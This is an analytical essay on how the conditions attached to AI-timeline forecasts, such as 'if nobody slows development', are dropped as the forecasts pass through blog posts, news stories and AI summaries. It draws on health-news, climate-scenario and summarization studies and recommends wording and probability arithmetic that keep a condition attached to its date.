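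*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) keeps the word "potential" in its title. RSI is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, then lists what could prevent it: "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop." He adds that the estimates could be wrong or the labs could hit a bottleneck.

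Mowshowitz makes one slip, calling the range from 1.3 to 3 a "CI", or confidence interval. That range was METR's informal statement of what would not surprise its staff. Its statistical interval was 1.5 to 2.8 and applied to the benchmark index.

The 80% estimate lost its qualifications more completely. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, begins by saying that METR estimates that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year and that "80% of this acceleration is due to AI itself". This omits METR's "perhaps" and its restriction to the current acceleration, which matters because METR suspected other causes in late 2025. Tadepalli goes on to argue that AI's true share is below 50%, which does conflict with METR's estimate, but the claim Tadepalli disputes is firmer than the one METR made.

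### From a measurement to "if acceleration compounds"

The next day, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) turned the measurement into a forecast. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The article's subtitle reads, "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". It includes both a condition and, in the word "naive", a warning about the method.

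Forecasts that start from the same measurement can differ greatly depending on the condition they assume, as a made-up example shows. Suppose AI progress now runs at twice its old speed, so that a year's worth of old progress takes six months. If the speed stays constant, the next twelve months bring two years' worth. If the speed instead doubles each time AI gains another year's worth, the first year's worth still takes six months, but the next takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. The steps 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … add up to twelve months, so mathematically an unlimited amount of progress fits into one year, though real progress would reach some limit first.

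Cotra argues that AI must already be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra treats overall capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of a company's algorithms, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, and compute still does, then doubling the total from two units to four requires three from algorithms, three times their old rate. If algorithms used to contribute two units out of three, doubling the total to six requires five from them, 2.5 times their old rate. Cotra estimates a multiple of about 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

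Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on the computing power they need to test their ideas. If the two matter equally, and computing power stays on its old trend, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, which raises the requirement further, to "maybe" ten times. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, and notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

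That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the figure of twelve comes from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. Tadepalli, who came to regret relying on the same polls in an earlier article, points out that METR itself treated them as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli objects to the assumption that experiment compute stayed on trend. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. If experiment compute had grown to twice its trend level, that alone would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast, and AI would have to account for less of the speedup. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not experiment compute.

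This argument is a good reason to doubt the 80%, but a weaker reason to accept any particular lower figure, because it is based on what a sensible company would do and not on Anthropic's accounts. If the company bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI arguably deserves part of the credit for that too.

Tadepalli also tests the large speed-ups by their implications. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep frontier AI, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. However, the alternative was GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the 1.3 measures the gain from newer models. The gain over having no AI must be larger.

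### The November forecast

The AI Futures Project published its forecast on 10 November. Nothing important had been lost at this point. Lifland and colleagues repeat METR's range of 1.3 to 3, keep the "perhaps" before the 80%, and introduce what follows with "If they're right".

They then reduce the report to a single figure, a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. That is roughly the result of attributing 80% of the increase in METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Applying the same 80% to the ends of METR's informal range gives about 1.2 to 2.6. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli argues, the figure is under 1.5.

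Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. In August the group had judged that real progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, but it now estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the new figures in several ways. The simple methods mostly put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. One method assumed that progress would continue at its recent pace without accelerating further, and still put SAR by the end of 2027, so that result does not depend on Cotra's condition. The group warns at the start of the post that they wrote it quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

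The post attaches its condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", to SAR but not to its title or to the 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. This condition is also looser than the August one, which required development to go as fast as technically feasible. If a company postponed one training run by a few weeks to improve security, the August condition would no longer hold, but few people would call the delay a substantial slowdown.

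A few lines later, the post says that if SAR is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause AI development or substantially slow it. So the forecasters were asking readers to make the forecast's condition false. If development is paused or substantially slowed and SAR does not arrive in 2027, the forecast will not have been wrong.

### How the forecast travelled

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published eight days later, kept more of the conditions than the other retellings. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says that "if we do nothing to slow down", it would be surprising but not shocking for nothing close to SAR to exist by the end of 2028. If companies or governments act to limit progress, he adds, "these timelines become longer". He also worries that some people are already treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when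 it is only a possibility.

On 19 November the military news site Defense One published Croxton's article *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), whose headline continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The government technology site Nextgov also ran it under the same headline. The headline has two hedges, "may" and "as soon as", and the line beneath it has another, "potentially creating a runaway loop", but neither line includes a condition.

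The lost condition matters less here because a claim that something may happen stays true without its condition, as long as the condition itself is possible. If superintelligence could arrive next year provided nobody slows down, and it is possible that nobody will, then it could arrive next year. But a claim that something is likely can become false when its condition is dropped. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and considers a slowdown as likely as not, the overall chance is 35%. "Will likely arrive" is then accurate only with the condition attached.

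Tadepalli's article of 22 November made the stronger kind of claim. Its short version, "they predict superintelligence in 2027", left out the condition and the probability, and also changed the outcome. The AI Futures Project forecasts TED-AI and superintelligence as separate milestones. Tadepalli defines TED-AI correctly one sentence earlier, so an attentive reader can see the substitution, but anyone who quotes only the short version passes on a forecast of a different event.

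The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, later that month. Near the start, Patel described Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him and restored the condition, saying that people will probably lose control of AI "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". He thought companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, or perhaps in 2028 or 2029, and called 2027 "slightly more likely than not".

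The written introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives two versions of Kokotajlo's view. One says he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI more competent than any human expert, at over 50%. This keeps the probability and the outcome but drops the condition. The other, at the end, says "Daniel, of course, expects superintelligence next year."

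"Expects" is hard to reconcile with what Kokotajlo said in those opening minutes. In his account, superintelligence follows from automated research. If automated research is only slightly more likely than not in 2027, and the step from there to superintelligence may take longer or stall, then the chance of superintelligence in 2027 should be about 50% at most. He may have made a stronger claim later in the conversation, when the guests turned to predictions for 2027, but the more careful version appears a few paragraphs earlier in the same introduction.

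### Does superhuman research lead to superhuman everything?

Tadepalli also has an objection to the forecast that doesn't depend on a slowdown. METR's evidence is about AI speeding up AI research, but TED-AI must also master fields such as law and biology. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research, so any sign that research is speeding up also moves the forecast for TED-AI earlier. People who expect slow progress dispute that step, because faster AI research may not supply the data TED-AI needs from other fields.

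If TED-AI cannot arrive before SAR, its chance of arriving before 2028 is the chance that SAR arrives by then multiplied by the chance that, if it does, TED-AI also arrives before 2028. METR's report is evidence about the first chance. Suppose it leads a reader to raise their estimate of that chance from 20% to 60%. If they put the second chance at 70%, their forecast for TED-AI should rise from 14% to 42%. If they put it at 10%, their forecast should rise only from 2% to 6%, so they can accept every figure METR published without expecting TED-AI in 2027.

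This assumption differs from the condition about a slowdown. The 35–65% range does not apply to worlds in which governments intervene, but it is meant to cover worlds in which SAR arrives and TED-AI does not follow. The forecasters had to estimate how likely those worlds are. Tadepalli objects that their estimate was too low, and that METR's report gave them no new reason to consider those worlds so unlikely.

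On the other side, Mowshowitz argues that a company with SAR would use it to build better AI and so reach TED-AI quickly. Kokotajlo told Patel that weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly" once research was automated. He could well be right, since learning from less data is a problem AI researchers work on. But learning from less data would not help with facts that nobody has collected yet, such as the results of a two-year clinical trial. Tadepalli finds this general kind of bottleneck plausible but admits not having studied the question enough to argue for it.

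Erdil doubts the feedback loop itself. He gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%. These are probabilities for the condition Cotra stated as "if acceleration compounds." Patel reports that both guests considered the gap between them fairly small.

The gap between the two estimates may be even smaller. Kokotajlo's number is probably conditional on no slowdown, as his group's forecasts are, but Erdil did not say whether his is. If Erdil allowed for some chance that governments intervene, his estimate for a world without intervention would be higher than 10–20% and closer to Kokotajlo's.

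## Why do conditions get dropped, and what wording keeps them?

Researchers have studied the loss of qualifications most closely in health news, where much of it happens before reporters write their stories, in summaries that the scientists themselves approved. Journalists, other researchers and people using language models then drop more qualifications when they repeat the claims.

### The author's own summary

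*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal papers they described and with any news coverage, which came to 668 stories. It looked for press releases and stories that went beyond the paper by giving readers stronger advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying a result from animals or cells to people.

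The findings on animal studies are the closest parallel to a forecast losing its condition. "The drug shrinks tumours in mice" makes no direct claim about people, just as "by 2030 if compute keeps growing" makes none about a world where compute stops growing. Of the press releases on animal, cell or simulation studies, 36% made stronger claims about people than the paper did. When a release did this, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when the release stuck to the paper.

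The pattern was similar for causes (81% against 18%) and for advice (58% against 17%). The percentages for causes and the number of stories in each group imply that about 75 of the roughly 105 stories that overstated a cause followed a release that had already overstated it.

Direct copying probably explains most of these correlations, because press releases are the main source of science news. But a tempting result might also lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. A related paper, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reports that the link between overstated releases and overstated news remained strong.

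AI forecasters seldom have a press office, so their own titles, blog posts and threads serve as press releases, and these can omit a forecast's conditions. The AI Futures Project's November title had no condition. The abstract of the large January 2024 survey of AI researchers includes the condition "If science continues undisrupted". But AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, wrote in a blog post that the expected time to human-level performance "dropped 1-5 decades", without mentioning that one of the two forecasts behind this range assumed undisrupted science.

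### Retelling and citation

A condition is easy to drop because the forecast is still a complete sentence without it. "AI will do X by 2030" is shorter and more newsworthy than the version with an "if", and people who hear only that version can't tell that anything is missing.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how messages change as people pass them on. The first person in each ten-person chain read articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different between chains. Participants passed on their sense of how dangerous triclosan was more faithfully than the facts, because they changed the message to fit what they already believed.

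A similar process could affect AI forecasts. Someone alarmed by AI has little reason to remember "unless governments intervene", and someone who thinks the field is hype may remember only that a famous researcher said language models won't get there. However, the experiment was about a chemical, and its participants spoke from memory, while people who repeat AI forecasts can usually look back at the text.

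A forecast's condition is likely to be lost after a few retellings, even if most people who repeat the forecast include it. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of including the condition. After four retellings, the chance that it survives is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The loss also tends to be permanent, because a person who never heard the condition can restore it only by going back to the original. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo could restore his own condition because he was part of the conversation.

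Written citations don't always prevent this, even though they lead back to the source. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations between them on the claim that a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a particular muscle disorder. Most of the citations went to papers that supported the claim, while papers with contrary data went largely uncited. Some authors cited a paper as having established the claim when it had only proposed it.

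The same thing has happened in research on surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation analysis of 72 papers, only two of which cited an article that questioned whether the operation works. According to the paper, the analysis confirmed Greenberg's findings, including the "conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone".

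Repeating a hypothesis as fact drops a hedge, and repeating "if C, then A" as "A" drops a condition. In both cases, citing the original gives the new version the original's authority, and few readers check whether the two match. The RAND review that gave 2047 without "if science continues undisrupted" is now a respectable source for the unconditional date. An official who cites RAND instead of the survey will quote the review accurately but misstate the survey's forecast.

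Checking the whole chain is possible but laborious. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced claims about irrigation's share of food and water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. The researchers followed each citation path to its end and recorded when it stopped at a document that gave no source or did not make the claim. The same method would work for a forecast date for an AI capability, but researchers would also need to record the first document in which the condition is missing.

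### Summaries by language models

Many people now learn about research from AI summaries. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested how well such summaries preserve the limits on a finding. The study collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of abstracts from leading science and medical journals.

They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a number or a restriction on who the result applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking other treatments. Llama 3.3's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses,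 the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80% chance is odds of 4.) In one set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. Given a simple request to summarize them, Llama 3.3 gave broad conclusions in 89 summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and Claude 2 in 19. None of the Claude models gave broad conclusions at a rate significantly different from that of the originals.

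Human experts did better than AI models when Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 medical articles. The experts were specialists writing for a medical newsletter, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. But the specialists were writing for other doctors, and other writers, such as a marketing department, might have done worse than the models.

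Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made their summaries worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request. DeepSeek went from 46 broad summaries out of 100 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have prompted more of it, but they did not test this explanation.

The models in that study date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models people use at the end of 2026, but the problem may remain. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret generic claims, which leave out how many people they cover, such as "parental warmth is protective". The groups interpreted them differently, and the models may read such claims more broadly than the writers intended. If so,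 their summaries would be too broad even when they copy the original closely.

Which part of a document the model reads also matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The test covered one model and a small set of journals from one publisher. Still, a model that can't get past a paywall will see only the abstract, so it can't preserve a condition that appears only in the body of the paper.

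Language models produced most of the RAND review that left the condition off the 2047 forecast. That fits the pattern, but a person could just as easily have dropped it.

### When the condition looks like the normal course of events

In all the losses described so far, somebody cut the words that stated the condition. A condition can also disappear when the words survive but readers take them to describe what will happen anyway. Climate science is the best comparison because its projections have the same form as many AI forecasts. A climate projection gives the amount of warming expected if emissions follow a particular path.

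*"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (Bray and von Storch, 2009) reports a survey in which a sizeable minority of climate scientists did not keep to the IPCC's distinction between a projection, which depends on a scenario, and a prediction. Some associated "projection" with probable developments, and others associated "prediction" with merely possible ones. If specialists with an official glossary don't agree on which word signals a condition, newspaper readers are unlikely to recognize the condition from the word alone.

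The climate scenario RCP8.5 showed how much confusion a convenient label can cause. It was one of four standard pathways that climate modellers used in the 2010s, named for 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) explain in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* that it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. It assumed no climate policy and a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and under those conditions temperatures would rise by nearly 5°C. Hausfather and Peters thought a rise of about 3°C was more likely under the policies governments already had in 2020.

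But researchers, policymakers and journalists widely described RCP8.5 as "business as usual". It leaves out the coal boom and suggests that the world is already heading for that scenario, even though the phrase sounds like a condition, roughly "if we carry on as we are". A reader who hears "5°C under business as usual" will reasonably think 5°C is the forecast unless somebody acts.

AI forecasts have their own versions of this phrase, such as "on current trends" and "the baseline". "On current trends" could mean either the long-run trend in METR's task lengths or the faster recent one. It also makes the trend's continuation sound like a default that needs no defence, when the whole dispute may be about whether the trend will hold.

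### How outlets retold the survey of AI researchers

The survey that gave the 2047 date is a good test of what happens to a condition when a forecast is repeated, because its abstract states the condition in the same sentence as the dates. Under that condition, it gives a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, of machines outperforming humans at every task. The 2047 date is now mainly of historical interest, since AI Impacts has published a newer survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes "sooner than we thought".

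Four news outlets retold that result in different ways: VentureBeat; The Decoder, in *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*; TIME, in *Katja Grace*, a short profile of the survey's lead author by Pillay (2024); and the Washington Examiner, in *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024).

| Retelling | Is the condition next to the date? | What else changed |
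|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Yes at first, but not in the headline or when the article returns to 2047 | The headline rounds 23 years down to 20 |
| The Decoder | Yes | "Undisrupted" became "unabated" |
| Pillay | Yes, reworded | "Every task" became "almost every task", and a two-year shift became a decade |
| Washington Examiner | No | "Every possible task" became the survey's 39 sample tasks |

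Three of the four included the condition at least once, which is better than the health research might suggest. Four articles are too few to support a percentage, but VentureBeat's both keeps and drops the condition. Its first account of the result follows the abstract almost word for word, including the condition. Later it says that respondents predicted "a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047" (HLMI stands for "high-level machine intelligence"), 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. This closely follows a sentence in the body of the paper, where Grace and colleagues give the condition in one paragraph and the date in the next. VentureBeat repeated only the sentence with the date.

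The same writer, on the same day, kept the condition when it was in the same sentence as the number and dropped it when the two were separated. The writer may also have thought one mention was enough, but someone who quotes only the later passage won't know there was an earlier one.

Keeping the condition did not guarantee accuracy. Pillay wrote that the 10% date, 2027, was a decade earlier than in the previous survey, but it had moved by only two years, from 2029. The 50% date had moved by 13 years, and Pillay probably mixed up the two. The Decoder's word "unabated" changes the condition more subtly. If science slowed down without any major disruption, the original forecast would still apply, but The Decoder's version would not.

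The Washington Examiner's version contradicts the survey's answers. One of the 39 tasks was solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, and respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing that within 27 years, by around 2050. AI can't have a 50% chance of doing all 39 tasks by 2047 if it doesn't have a 50% chance of doing one of them until 2050. The full forecast has a similar problem because "every task" also includes mathematics. The respondents were therefore not entirely consistent.

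The survey's best-known result involved a second condition. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. It also reports an objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who had declined to take part. Some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually be built, and not every researcher expects that. The answers to those questions are conditional probabilities, P(A|C), so a reader who doubts that such machines are possible would have to lower them before using them. The Washington Examiner kept the condition, writing that AI could cause an extinction-level event "if it ever becomes more intelligent than humans".

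All this coverage may also have left out how much the answers depended on the wording of the question, which is more important than either condition. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and the other half for the year in which it would reach a given probability. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. The published date of 2047 combines the two. VentureBeat warned that question framing influences the answers, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that it could double the wait.

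### From health and climate to AI

The health studies measured things like whether a writer kept "in mice" or "over 26 weeks". None counted lost "if" clauses in forecasts. The phrases they tracked resemble conditions because they limit where a claim applies and the sentence reads well without them. I expect the general pattern to carry over to AI, including the loss in authors' own summaries, but not the percentages.

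Missing conditions are harder to restore in AI forecasts than in reports of health studies. A health study's limits are facts about what the researchers did, and anyone can look them up in the methods section. But a forecaster's condition is partly a choice that the forecaster may not have made yet. The AI Futures Project did not decide until August 2026 whether its dates allowed for a slowdown, so no press officer or reporter could have supplied that condition before then.

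Much of the argument about AI timelines takes place in public between people who read one another's posts, so an author whose forecast is repeated without its condition can correct the mistake within days. Health researchers rarely get that chance when a newspaper misreports their findings.

The climate comparison is closer in form, particularly for forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down, because a scenario without climate policy also leaves out what governments might do. Climate scientists publish several scenarios side by side and state the emissions for each, whereas an AI forecast usually comes with one condition in a few words. Even with this added protection, many people dropped the conditions from climate scenarios.

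### Do caveats cost attention?

Many authors leave conditions out of their summaries because they fear that a cautious claim won't get coverage. Sumner and colleagues found little support for this fear. News outlets covered 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Releases with a caveat about causes got more coverage than those without one (69% against 51%), but few releases had such caveats, and this difference could also be due to chance. Press officers may also have added caveats mainly when they already expected a lot of interest.

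*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine press offices. The researchers assigned each release to one of four groups: some had their headlines and main claims aligned with the evidence, some had an explicit statement added about whether the study could show cause and effect, some had both changes, and some had neither. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

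Press offices in the trial did not always use the researchers' changes, and some releases in the comparison group were already cautious. When the researchers grouped releases by assignment, 15% of news stories contained a caveat if the release was supposed to have one, compared with 10% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. When they grouped releases by what the text actually said, the figures were 20% and 0%. This second comparison is no longer randomised, so other differences between the releases might explain part of the gap. Caveats did not clearly reduce coverage in either comparison.

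Readers don't seem to mind caveats either. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) gave people science news stories with and without caveats and found that the caveats communicated caution without lowering interest.

The trial partly supports the usual objection that people ignore long caveats. When a press release contained a caveat, four out of five news stories left it out. The wording of the main claim carried over more often. When a release's headline matched the strength of the evidence, 60% of news headlines did too, compared with 32% when it didn't. The gap was much smaller when releases were compared by the group they were assigned to, 56% against 52%. The 60% for headlines and the 20% for caveats measure different things, so they don't prove that one method is three times as good as the other. But they suggest that a condition is more likely to be repeated if it is part of the claim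 than if it is in a separate warning after it.

Press offices can change their habits, too. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that 28% of relevant releases overstated causation in 2014, compared with 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues published their widely reported paper. Other things may have caused the drop, and the corresponding decline in news stories was not statistically significant.

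### Wording that keeps the condition

The most useful change is to put the condition in the same clause as the date everywhere the date appears, including the title, the abstract, the chart caption and the post announcing the result, because a reporter or a language model may work from only one of them. The condition can be as short as the four words "if science continues undisrupted", which three of the four news articles kept.

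Consider a forecast in a common style:

> We expect AI to be able to do X by 2030. Our estimates assume continued growth in training compute.

A reporter will quote the first sentence and skip the second. "Expect" also leaves the probability unclear. The forecaster could write this instead:

> If training compute keeps growing, there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do X by the end of 2030. We estimate the overall chance at 45%, which includes the possibility that compute stops growing.

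The two numbers are consistent if the forecaster gives compute a 70% chance of continuing to grow, and gives AI a 10% chance of doing X if compute stops growing (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%). Each sentence in this version is true by itself, so someone who quotes only one still passes on a correct forecast, whether it's the conditional one in the first sentence or the overall one in the second. A careless writer can still drop the condition from the first sentence and report a flat 60%, but the 45% in the next sentence makes the mistake easier for a reader or an editor to catch.

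Reporters given both numbers may repeat only the more dramatic one, and nobody seems to have tested whether a second figure helps readers or confuses them. Some forecasters have no good estimate of how likely their condition is to hold, but they can at least say so in the same place: "We have not estimated the chance that compute stops growing."

Forecasters should state what has to happen for the forecast to apply. "If companies keep tripling their training compute each year" is better than "on current trends", because a reader can disagree with it. The RCP8.5 episode is a good reason to avoid "business as usual" altogether. Scenario names need the same care, because people will keep using them long after they have forgotten the assumptions. Hardly anybody would have mistaken RCP8.5 for a forecast if it had been called "No new policy, five times the coal".

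It also helps to say who made the forecast and when. "AI researchers expect machines to outperform humans by 2047" is a generic, present-tense claim of the kind Peters and Chin-Yee counted. "Researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 50% chance by 2047, if science continues undisrupted" is longer, but it doesn't become a claim about what experts think today. This is why Peters and Chin-Yee recommend summarizing research in the past tense.

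People who repeat a forecast can preserve its condition by quoting the sentence from the original that contains both the date and the condition. If no sentence has both, they will have to combine them themselves. Anyone who uses a language model to summarize a forecast should compare the summary with the source, since most models in the 2025 study did worse when given a general request for accuracy. Asking specifically for every "if" and "assuming" attached to a date seems more promising, but the study did not test this.

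A forecaster who listed every assumption would produce the kind of long caveat that people ignore. The sentence that gives the date has room for one condition, perhaps two, and the best choice is the one that would change the probability most. In the example above, assuming that compute keeps growing raises the probability from 45% to 60%, so that condition belongs in the sentence. If assuming that no major earthquake hits Taiwan would raise it only from 45% to 46%, that assumption can go in the fuller record behind the forecast.

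## How much does a dropped condition matter, and which number should a forecaster give?

Dropping a condition makes some forecasts badly wrong and barely affects others. The size of the error depends on how likely the condition is to fail and how much the forecast would change if it did.

### The size of the error

Take again the claim that AI will be able to do X by the end of 2030 (A) if training compute keeps growing (C). The futures in which AI can do X fall into two groups, those where compute keeps growing and those where it doesn't. The first group's share of all futures is the chance that compute keeps growing times the chance of X when it does, or P(C) × P(A|C). The second group's share is P(not C) × P(A|not C). Adding the two gives the overall forecast:

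P(A) = P(C) × P(A|C) + P(not C) × P(A|not C)

Suppose X has a 60% chance if compute keeps growing and a 10% chance if it stops. If compute is 90% likely to keep growing, the overall forecast is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. If continued growth is only 50% likely, it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. A newspaper that drops the condition and prints a flat 60% is 5 points too high in the first case and 25 points too high in the second.

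Subtracting P(A) from P(A|C), and using the fact that P(C) and P(not C) add up to 1, gives the error directly:

P(A|C) − P(A) = P(not C) × [P(A|C) − P(A|not C)]

The bracket is the difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. The error from dropping C is therefore at most the probability that C fails. If a forecast assumes that a disaster with a 1% chance won't happen, leaving out that assumption makes the forecast wrong by at most one percentage point. When C makes A less likely, the bracket is negative and the shortened forecast is too low.

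Dropping a condition can cause an error that is small in percentage points but large as a ratio or in years. Since P(A) is at least P(C) × P(A|C), the conditional figure can be up to 1/P(C) times the overall one, which means up to twice as high if the condition has a 50% chance and up to ten times as high if it has a 10% chance. Suppose a forecaster gives X a 50% chance by 2030 and a 56% chance by 2033 if compute keeps growing, and no chance otherwise. If growth is 90% likely, the overall chance is 45% by 2030 and reaches 50% only in 2033. Dropping the condition therefore overstates the 2030 probability by five points and puts the median date three years too early.

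In a large survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Some questions assumed "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in 2050 in that scenario, and 2.5% overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title, the higher rate would make the 2050 economy 25% larger, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. But economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance on average, so anyone who reports the 3.5% without the scenario drops a condition that economists think probably won't be met.

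Whether an error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a city can spend $4 million on a retraining programme that will save it $10 million if AI can do X by 2030, and nothing otherwise. The programme is worth the money if the chance of X is above 40%. A city that reads "60%" will go ahead, which is the right choice if the true overall figure is 55% but the wrong one if it is 35%. Moving from 60% to below 40% takes an error of more than 20 points, so by the error formula, the missing condition can reverse the decision only if it has more than a 20% chance of failing.

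### Several conditions at once

Most AI timelines depend on several conditions. Todd's case for AGI by 2030, for example, needs all four of his drivers of progress to continue. A sceptic might give each driver an 80% chance of continuing and multiply these to get a 41% chance that all four do. If AGI has a 60% chance when all four continue, the sceptic multiplies again and concludes that the overall chance is 25%.

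The first multiplication is correct only if the four drivers continue or stop independently, and they probably don't, because all of them need money and chips. Suppose investment has an 80% chance of holding up. If it does, each driver has a 95% chance of continuing, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Each driver still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all four continue is 0.8 × 0.95⁴ + 0.2 × 0.2⁴, or 65%. Depending on how they are related, four conditions with an 80% chance each could have anywhere from a 20% to an 80% chance of all holding.

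The last multiplication is valid only if AGI is impossible when even one driver stalls. That would be true under an "only if" claim, but better reinforcement learning might make up for weaker pretraining. If AGI still had a 30% chance after one or more drivers stalled, the overall forecast would be 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.3, or about 50%. The sceptic's 25% is half that, even though the individual estimates are the same.

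Multiplying the conditions' separate chances can also give a figure that is too high, when one condition makes another less likely. If AI visibly speeds up AI research, governments have more reason to slow development. Suppose the speed-up has a 60% chance, and the chance that nobody slows development is 80% overall but only 70% if the speed-up happens. Multiplying 60% by 80% gives a 48% chance of both, but the correct figure is 60% × 70%, or 42%. To avoid this error, a forecaster should estimate each condition's chance assuming the earlier ones have held.

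Long lists of minor conditions are easier to handle. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, whether or not they are related. Ten unstated conditions that each have a 1% chance of failing can therefore shift a forecast by at most ten percentage points.

Adding a condition can also make a forecast date later. When Lifland and colleagues required their model runs to match an acceleration figure for May 2026 as well as one for November, the median date for SAR moved later, because runs that had already sped up by May typically grew more slowly after that.

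### Disagreements that come only from the conditions

Suppose two forecasters both believe that X has a 60% chance if compute keeps growing and a 10% chance if it stops, and that growth is as likely as not. If one publishes the conditional forecast of 60% and the other publishes the overall forecast of 35%, readers may assume that they disagree about AI. Members of the AI Futures Project could have differed in this way without noticing until August 2026, when they settled on a common condition.

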